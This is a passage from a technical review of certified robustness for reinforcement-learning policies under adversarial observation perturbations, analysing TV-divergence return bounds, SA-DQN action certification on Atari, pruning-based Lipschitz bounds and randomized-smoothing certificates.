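Lien, Hsieh and Wang (2023), in *Revisiting Domain Randomization via Relaxed State-Adversarial Policy Optimization*, similarly warn that a related bound containing R_max/(1−γ)² can be vacuous in MuJoCo tasks unless the attacked environment is very close to the average one. Their adversary changes the true state instead of the observation, so their result is only analogous to those for observation attacks.

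The theorem inspired the training idea that reducing the divergence makes a policy lose less under attack. The attack results are therefore evidence about that idea, and they neither confirm nor refute the theorem itself. The gains from adding the penalty support the idea, but the results for the penalty alone on Hopper and Walker2d show that reducing the divergence is not enough by itself.

### Divergence against loss

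None of these three studies plots each policy's divergence together with its loss of return, which would be a more direct test. The 2020 paper lists proven limits on the KL divergence for SA-PPO and on the range of actions for SA-DDPG, but separately from the returns under attack. The 2026 paper reports returns but no measured divergence.

The 2021 paper comes closest to such a test in an experiment that varies the penalty weight κ on Hopper. At every weight tested, SA-PPO had a lower attacked return than the best ATLA agents. At the largest weight, κ = 1, even its clean return was only 1,436. A larger weight should reduce the divergence, but without measuring the divergence, we can't tell whether the penalty failed to make the policy less sensitive or made it less sensitive without protecting the return.

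One could separate these explanations by training many policies for the same task with different penalty weights and keeping their actions random during testing. Each policy would need two estimates: the average TV distance D̄ on fresh clean episodes and the discounted loss under the strongest attack found. Under the averaged bound, the true loss plotted against the true D̄ lies on or below a line of slope 2R_max/(1−γ)². A point clearly above the line would indicate a measurement error, such as an R_max that is too low or a search that missed the worst observation.

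The scatter below the line would be more informative about the penalty. If policies with a smaller D̄ nearly always lose less return, D̄ is a good training target even though the bound is far too loose. If policies with the same D̄ lose very different amounts, the consequences of each changed action matter more, and weighting the divergence by the spread of action values should predict the losses better.

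The plot should also show clean returns, because the penalty can improve training in other ways. In the 2020 Humanoid experiments, SA-PPO with gradient search had a clean return 1,353 points higher than plain PPO's, so part of its advantage under attack may have come from walking better.

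## Can the bound certify a minimum return?

A return certificate is a proven lower limit on a policy's return over a whole episode under any allowed attack. Testing a policy against particular adversaries can't establish this limit, because it only measures the return lost to those adversaries. In principle, the corrected bound guarantees a return of at least the clean return minus 2R_max δ/(1−γ)². But this value is often lower than the worst return the task allows, in which case the bound guarantees nothing.

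### When the bound becomes vacuous

No attack can cost more than 2R_max/(1−γ), the full range of possible returns. The corrected bound is smaller than this only if

$$\frac{2R_{\max}\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2} < \frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \delta < 1-\gamma$$

Whatever the size of the rewards, the bound can certify a minimum return at γ = 0.99 only if the adversary can't shift more than 1% of the action probability in any state. The effective horizon at this discount is 100 steps, so a 1% shift changes about one action in that time, and the bound treats all reward after that change as lost.

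For a Gaussian policy with one motor, this limit allows the mean action to shift by about 2.5% of the standard deviation, as mentioned earlier. An engineer who relies on Pinsker's inequality has to prove that the KL divergence stays below 0.0002 in every state.

These thresholds apply to a policy with the highest possible clean return. A policy with a lower clean return is closer to the lowest possible return, so the bound becomes useless at a smaller δ. If its clean return is halfway between the lowest and highest possible values, the bound is already useless at δ = 0.5%.

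The exact worst-case formula from the coupling argument never exceeds the range, but a useful guarantee still requires a very small δ. The formula limits the share of the range that an attack can destroy to δ/(1−γ+γδ). To keep this share at or below f, the divergence can be at most

$$\delta = \frac{f\,(1-\gamma)}{1-f\gamma}$$

For f = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this is 0.11%, which is equivalent to shifting the mean action by about 0.28% of the standard deviation.

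Undiscounted episodes have a similar threshold. The approximate limit R_max δT(T+1) reaches the full range of returns, 2R_max T, when δ = 2/(T+1). For 1,000 steps, this is about 0.2%, or two changed actions per episode. Limiting the loss to 10% of the range requires a δ of about 0.021%.

| Task | Simple bound is vacuous from | Largest δ for a loss of 10% of the range | Largest δ for a loss of 50% |
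|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps, undiscounted | 18% | 1.9% | 13% |
| 1,000 steps, undiscounted | 0.20% | 0.021% | 0.16% |
| γ = 0.9 | 10% | 1.1% | 9.1% |
| γ = 0.99 | 1% | 0.11% | 0.99% |
| γ = 0.999 | 0.1% | 0.011% | 0.10% |

Such a certificate is plausible for a ten-step task, but for a robot that must walk for 1,000 steps, it requires a policy that hardly reacts to changes in its observations within each perturbation set.

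### Certified actions in four Atari games

A deterministic policy can meet such a strict requirement, because an attack may leave its action unchanged. Zhang and colleagues tested this with SA-DQN on four Atari games, where the adversary could change every pixel by up to 1/255 of the brightness range in every frame. They used convex relaxation to find the action certification rate, the share of frames in which they could prove that no allowed perturbation changes the action.

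The table shows average scores over 50 episodes for two versions of SA-DQN, one trained with convex relaxation and one with gradient search. The score for the convex-relaxation version is the lower of its scores under two attacks of different strength.

| Game | Certified actions, relaxation | Score, clean → attacked | Certified actions, gradient search | Score, clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
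| Pong | 100% | 21 → 21 | 0% | 21 → 21 |
| Freeway | 100% | 30 → 30 | 0% | 33.9 → 23.7 |
| BankHeist | 98.4% | 1,235 → 1,232 | 0% | 1,245 → 1,006 |
| RoadRunner | 47.5% | 44,638 → 44,678 | 0% | 34,032 → 20,402 |

In Pong and Freeway, the certificates prove that no allowed attack could have changed the score in those runs. The agent takes the same action in the first frame whatever the adversary shows, so the game continues as it would have without an attack. The same is true of every later frame, so the clean and attacked runs are identical and the argument needs no horizon factor.

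The 50 certified runs can also give a lower limit on the average score of new runs, if the starting conditions were drawn independently and the agent was fixed before the test. All 50 Pong runs were fully certified and ended with a score of 21, so with 95% confidence at least 94.2% of all runs would do the same. Even if an attack reduced the remaining 5.8% to the lowest possible score, −21, the average would be at least 18.6. The same calculation for Freeway, where scores cannot be negative, gives 28.3. Zhang and colleagues do not calculate these limits, but their data come close to certifying a minimum return for both games.

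The averaged bound gives nothing for the other two games. An uncertified frame may have D(s) = 1, so D̄ could be about 0.016 for BankHeist and 0.525 for RoadRunner. Zhang and colleagues trained the agents with γ = 0.99 and limited each reward to between −1 and 1. With those values, the bound on the loss is 320 for BankHeist and 10,500 for RoadRunner, while the largest possible loss is 200. (As noted earlier, the certification rate only approximates the discounted average.)

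BankHeist narrowly misses the 1% threshold, and the position of its uncertified frames could determine whether a minimum return can be certified. In a 1,000-frame episode, 16 frames (1.6%) would be uncertified. If they all come at the end, the clean and attacked runs are identical until then, and an attack can affect only 1.6% of the undiscounted reward range. If they come at the start, an attack might affect the whole range. If they are scattered at random, the discounted loss could be up to 62% of the range. The certification rate alone does not distinguish these cases, so it would help to publish when the first uncertified frame occurs in each run.

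The attacks barely lowered the scores in BankHeist and RoadRunner. This is compatible with a vacuous bound, because a frame is uncertified whenever the proof fails, even if no harmful perturbation exists. The Pong agent trained with gradient search had no certified actions, yet its score did not drop under attack. However, the attack was designed only to make the agent abandon its preferred action in each frame and did not account for later frames. The RoadRunner agent may be robust, or it may have a weakness that this attack could not exploit.

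### Why Zhang and colleagues certify actions and not returns

In Appendix E, Zhang and colleagues explain why they consider certifying a return infeasible for most tasks. At each uncertified frame, where an attack might change the action, one has to follow every action it could cause. With n uncertified frames and m possible actions in each, there are up to m^n runs. (The appendix prints n^m, with the two swapped.) With two possible actions per frame, the 16 uncertified frames in the BankHeist example give 65,536 runs, which a fast simulator could manage, but RoadRunner's 525 give about 10^158. Even these counts are too low, because a changed action leads to new frames that also need checking.

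Random starting conditions add to the problem because nobody can list them all. Zhang and colleagues compare this to image classification, where certified defenses usually guarantee accuracy on a particular test set but offer little guarantee for other images.

A minimum return is even harder to certify when actions are continuous. For SA-DDPG and SA-PPO, convex relaxation can bound how far an attack moves an action, but bounding the return also requires knowing how a slightly different action changes the reward and the next state. Zhang and colleagues expect this to be possible only for very simple systems such as the inverted pendulum. Even the bound on the action is often uninformative. For plain DDPG, the proven range of each action was usually close to 2, the full width of the interval from −1 to 1, and SA-DDPG reduced it by a factor of a few.

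Appendix E does not mention Theorem 5, although that theorem turns a limit on the policy's divergence into a limit on return without any knowledge of the environment. It does so by assuming the worst case, which makes the limit on return vacuous for long tasks.

### Pruning lowers the limit but may raise the loss

Pedley and colleagues derive δ from the sizes of the network's weights, so they need not check states one by one. A layer with weight matrix W can enlarge the difference between two inputs by at most a factor called the spectral norm of W. Multiplying these factors over all layers limits how far the output can move. The spectral norm rises or falls unpredictably when individual weights change, so Pedley and colleagues replace it with larger quantities that behave more simply:

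$$\tilde L = \prod_{\ell} \min\Big\{\|W_\ell\|_F,\; \sqrt{\|W_\ell\|_1 \|W_\ell\|_\infty}\Big\}$$

Here ‖W‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, while ‖W‖₁ and ‖W‖_∞ are the largest column sum and row sum of absolute weights. (The formula assumes activation functions that never enlarge a difference, such as ReLU or tanh.) For a Gaussian policy with standard deviation σ and perturbations of length at most ε, the divergence is then at most

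$$\delta \le \frac{\tilde L\,\varepsilon}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma}$$

Setting weights to zero cannot increase any of the sums in L̃, so it cannot increase the limit on δ or the resulting bound on the value gap.

However, a smaller upper limit does not imply a smaller loss. Consider a policy whose mean action is

$$\mu(x) = \max(0, x+1) - \max(0, x+1)$$

The two terms cancel, so the policy does not depend on its observation and no attack can affect it. Each of its two layers contributes a factor of √2 to L̃, giving L̃ = 2. Pruning the second output weight lowers L̃ to 1.41, but the mean action becomes max(0, x+1), which changes by the same amount as the observation near x = 0. With ε = 0.1 and σ = 0.1, the limit on δ drops from 0.80 to 0.56, while the true divergence at x = 0 rises from 0 to 0.38.

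The abstract states that "pruning never makes the policy less robust". The theorem proves only that pruning never raises the limit, and the example shows that pruning can make the policy itself less robust. Pruning every weight would make the policy ignore its observations, which would bring the limit to zero whatever return the policy earned. Pedley and colleagues account for the clean return lost to pruning with a separate term.

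The paper does not report L̃ for any trained policy. With its settings for the Hopper task (σ = 0.1, ε = 0.075 and γ = 0.99), the corrected bound is informative only if L̃ is below 0.033. The policy network has two hidden layers of 256 units and starts from orthogonal weight matrices. An orthogonal 256 × 256 matrix preserves the length of every vector, so its true factor is 1, but its ‖W‖_F is 16 and the alternative expression is typically about 14. Without further scaling, the network's three initial matrices together give an L̃ of around 80. Training and pruning change this figure, but they would have to reduce it by a factor of more than 2,000 for the bound to be informative.

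The tests also allowed larger perturbations than the theorem covers. The proof limits the perturbation's Euclidean length to ε, but the attacks could change every sensor reading by ε. With Hopper's 11 readings, the perturbation could be √11 (about 3.3) times as long as the proof allows.

The introduction reports that pruning raises "certified robustness" by up to 25%. Pedley and colleagues got this figure from experiments, not from the bound. They ran four known attacks, including MAD and RS, and divided each pruned policy's return by the unpruned policy's. They then chose the pruning level with the best average of clean and attacked performance, which favors levels that did well by chance.

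On Hopper, pruning the smallest 30% of the weights raised the average return under attack by 26% without lowering the clean return. But on Walker2d, one variant of this method lowered the average attacked return by 10% even at its best pruning level. That variant's weakest training run reached only 22% of the unpruned level, averaged over the attacks.

### Exact evaluation when the states can be listed

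For small problems, one can instead solve the attacked Bellman equation by the iteration described earlier. Zhang and colleagues stop once no value changes by more than a chosen threshold. At γ = 0.99, the values may still be off by up to 99 times the largest change in the last iteration, so one has to subtract that amount from the computed return to certify a minimum.

The correction is unnecessary if the algorithm starts with every value at its lowest possible level, −R_max/(1−γ), instead of at zero as published. Each update can then only raise the values, and never above the true attacked value, so the result is a valid lower bound whenever the calculation stops.

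The method works well for problems of moderate size. For example, a robot on a 100-by-100 grid might have four deterministic moves and face an adversary that can shift its displayed position by one cell in any direction. Each round covers 10,000 states, nine observations and four actions, or 360,000 combinations, which a computer handles in a fraction of a second. By contrast, Hopper's 11 readings would give 100 billion states even if each were divided into only ten levels.

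The adversary here has the same powers as in the TV bound, with a new set of allowed perturbations at every step. One could also evaluate an adversary with a limited budget for the whole episode by adding the remaining budget to the state.

### Adding noise to the observations

Randomized smoothing can also certify a minimum return. It adds random noise to every observation before the policy receives it, which makes a true observation and a slightly false one harder to tell apart. If the false observation lies at distance e from the true one and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in each reading, the TV distance between their noisy versions is 2Φ(e/2σ) − 1. The resulting action distributions can be no further apart than this, whatever the network, so smoothing gives a proven D(s) without analysing the network's weights.

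Li, Panda and Xiang (2026) review this work and extend it in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*. Most of the certificates they discuss rest on a different threat model from the state-adversarial MDP. The adversary has one budget for the whole episode. If δ_t is the perturbation at step t, then under a Euclidean budget of size ε

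$$\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{T} \|\delta_t\|_2^2} \le \varepsilon$$

The bound does not depend on the length of the episode, because the adversary has a single budget ε for all the observations. Each perturbation δ_t causes a KL divergence of ‖δ_t‖²/(2σ²), and these divergences add up to at most ε²/(2σ²) however the adversary divides its budget. By Pinsker's inequality, the TV distance between complete clean and attacked episodes is at most ε/(2σ), so the average return can fall by at most this fraction of its range.

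Kumar, Levine and Feizi developed a sharper version in 2021. As Li and colleagues describe it, they prove that one can replace any adversary, including one that adapts during the episode, with one that spends its entire budget on a single reading of the first observation. If the noisy policy completes its task with probability p, it then still does so under attack with probability at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \varepsilon/\sigma\big)$$

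For p = 0.99 and a budget equal to σ, this is 0.91. The simple bound from Pinsker's inequality gives only 0.49, because it does not account for how rarely the policy fails without an attack.

CROP (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) certifies both actions and returns. To certify an action, it averages the estimated action values over noisy copies of an observation. The best action's lead over the runner-up then determines how large a perturbation of that single observation must be before the action can change. To certify a return, CROP either samples noisy episodes or searches through the actions that an attack could cause. The search follows the approach described as impractical in Appendix E, but it can give tighter limits than sampling. It works best for short episodes with few uncertified states, because the number of branches can grow exponentially.

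CARRL, an earlier method by Lütjens, Everett and How, picks the action with the highest guaranteed value under perturbation. The guarantee applies to the network's estimate of that value, so it doesn't bound the actual return if the estimate is wrong.

### A certificate for cautious users

Li and colleagues certify a risk-averse measure of return instead of the average. For a total return X and a negative number β, it is

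$$\frac{1}{\beta} \ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta X}\big] \approx \mathbb{E}[X] + \frac{\beta}{2}\operatorname{Var}[X]$$

The more negative β is, the more the measure penalizes variation between episodes. The measure never exceeds the average return, so a lower bound on it is also a lower bound on the average.

Their method finds the lowest value over all distributions of episodes within a certain divergence of the unattacked one. This reduces to a convex problem with two unknowns, which they solve using sampled episodes. Because the episodes are sampled, the certificate holds with 99% confidence. With 10,000 episodes, the allowance for sampling error is about 1.6% of the range of the sampled quantity.

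Li and colleagues link the budget to the divergence by assuming that the adversary perturbs only the first observation, because the effects carry through the rest of the episode. This assumption is weaker support than the result of Kumar and colleagues, who derive the concentration on the first step. An adversary might do more harm by waiting for a critical moment. For a Euclidean budget, the KL argument above also covers an adversary that waits, but it gives a slightly looser limit.

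They tested the method on the Lunar Lander simulation, on balancing a pole on a cart and on deciding when to repair a machine. Risk-averse training usually gave higher certified limits than ordinary training, especially for large budgets, even when the certificate was for the average return. But too much risk aversion lowered the limits. On Lunar Lander, they rose as β in training went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8.

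The machine example suggests a reason. The best policy repairs the machine once its wear passes a threshold, and a risk-averse policy sets the threshold lower. A moderate error in the observed wear is then less likely to change the decision. An extremely cautious policy repairs the machine so early that the cost outweighs the benefit.

The attack budgets for Lunar Lander went up to 1, while the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05. The TV distance between the distributions of the true and false observations after noise is added is 0.38 at a budget of 0.05 and 0.95 at a budget of 0.2. At larger budgets, the two distributions hardly overlap, so a valid certificate can guarantee little more than the worst return the noisy policy could get.

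### A budget per step or per episode

A certificate for a total perturbation budget looks much stronger than it is if readers mistake the budget for a per-step limit. Perturbations of length e at each of T steps use a total Euclidean budget of e√T, so an adversary limited to e per step can use a total budget of about 32e over 1,000 steps.

Smoothing is still better than the TV bound under a per-step limit. The KL argument guarantees a loss within 10% of the range over 1,000 undiscounted steps for perturbations of up to 0.0063σ per step. Putting the smoothed policy's D(s) into the exact worst-case formula gives the same guarantee only up to 0.00054σ, about a twelfth as much.

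Both figures are tiny. In the Hopper tests, the adversary could change each of 11 readings by 0.075, a perturbation of length 0.25. Certifying a loss of at most 10% by the KL argument would require noise about 39 times each reading's normal variation, and no robot could walk with sensors that noisy. If 0.25 were the budget for the whole episode, noise about 1.2 times the normal variation would be enough, but it would still hide most of what the sensors measure.

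| Route | What the adversary may do | What the certificate covers | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected TV bound | show any observation in B(s) at every step | average return from any start | a proven δ well below 1−γ |
| Exact evaluation | the same | average return from every state | a short list of states and known transitions |
| Every action certified | change each pixel by up to 1/255 in every frame | the tested runs | a successful proof for every frame |
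| CROP with action search | make a bounded change to each observation | return from a given start | few possible action changes |
| Smoothing by Kumar and colleagues | spend one budget over the episode | average return of the noisy policy | noise during use, sampled episodes |
| Li and colleagues | spend one budget on the first observation | risk-averse return of the noisy policy | noise during use, sampled episodes |

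The right threat model depends on the attacker. Someone who broadcasts false GPS signals can keep doing so for hours, so a total budget would understate the danger. A total budget makes more sense if each falsified reading raises the chance of detection.

### Uses that remain for the TV bound

The bound can still help to rank policies, but only weakly. Of two policies with the same clean return, the one with the smaller proven D̄ has the higher guaranteed minimum. Once both values of D̄ exceed 1−γ, neither policy has a useful guarantee, and the ranking is a guess that has to be tested with attacks. The Atari results are mildly encouraging. In all four games, the agent trained with convex relaxation had more certified actions. It also scored higher under attack in three of them and tied in Pong. However, the comparison covers only eight agents, and part of the difference in certified actions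 may arise because the relaxation is looser for networks not trained with it.

The theorem supports the general form of the penalty but not its weight, as the training methods above showed. Andam and colleagues use the bound to adjust the weight, but the tolerance they aim for works like any other training setting. On Hopper, their RaC-SA agents returned 1,057 under the RS attack with a tolerance of 10%, 1,226 with 20% and 610 with 50%. If the tolerance reliably controlled the loss, the strictest setting, 10%, should give the smallest loss, though differences in clean return also affect these scores.

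The bound is most useful for setting a target before training starts. The engineer decides how much return an attack may remove, and the worst-case formula gives the target δ. With γ = 0.99 and a permitted loss of 10% of the range, the target δ is 0.11%. Comparing this with the δ that convex relaxation can prove for similar networks shows whether a certificate is realistic.

If the original target for δ can't be met, limiting how much a wrong action can lower the return may work better than making the policy less sensitive. Suppose R_max is 1 and the engineer can prove from the design of the task that no wrong action lowers the later return by more than 4. For the same permitted loss, the bound based on the spread of action values then allows a δ of 5%, about 45 times the original target.
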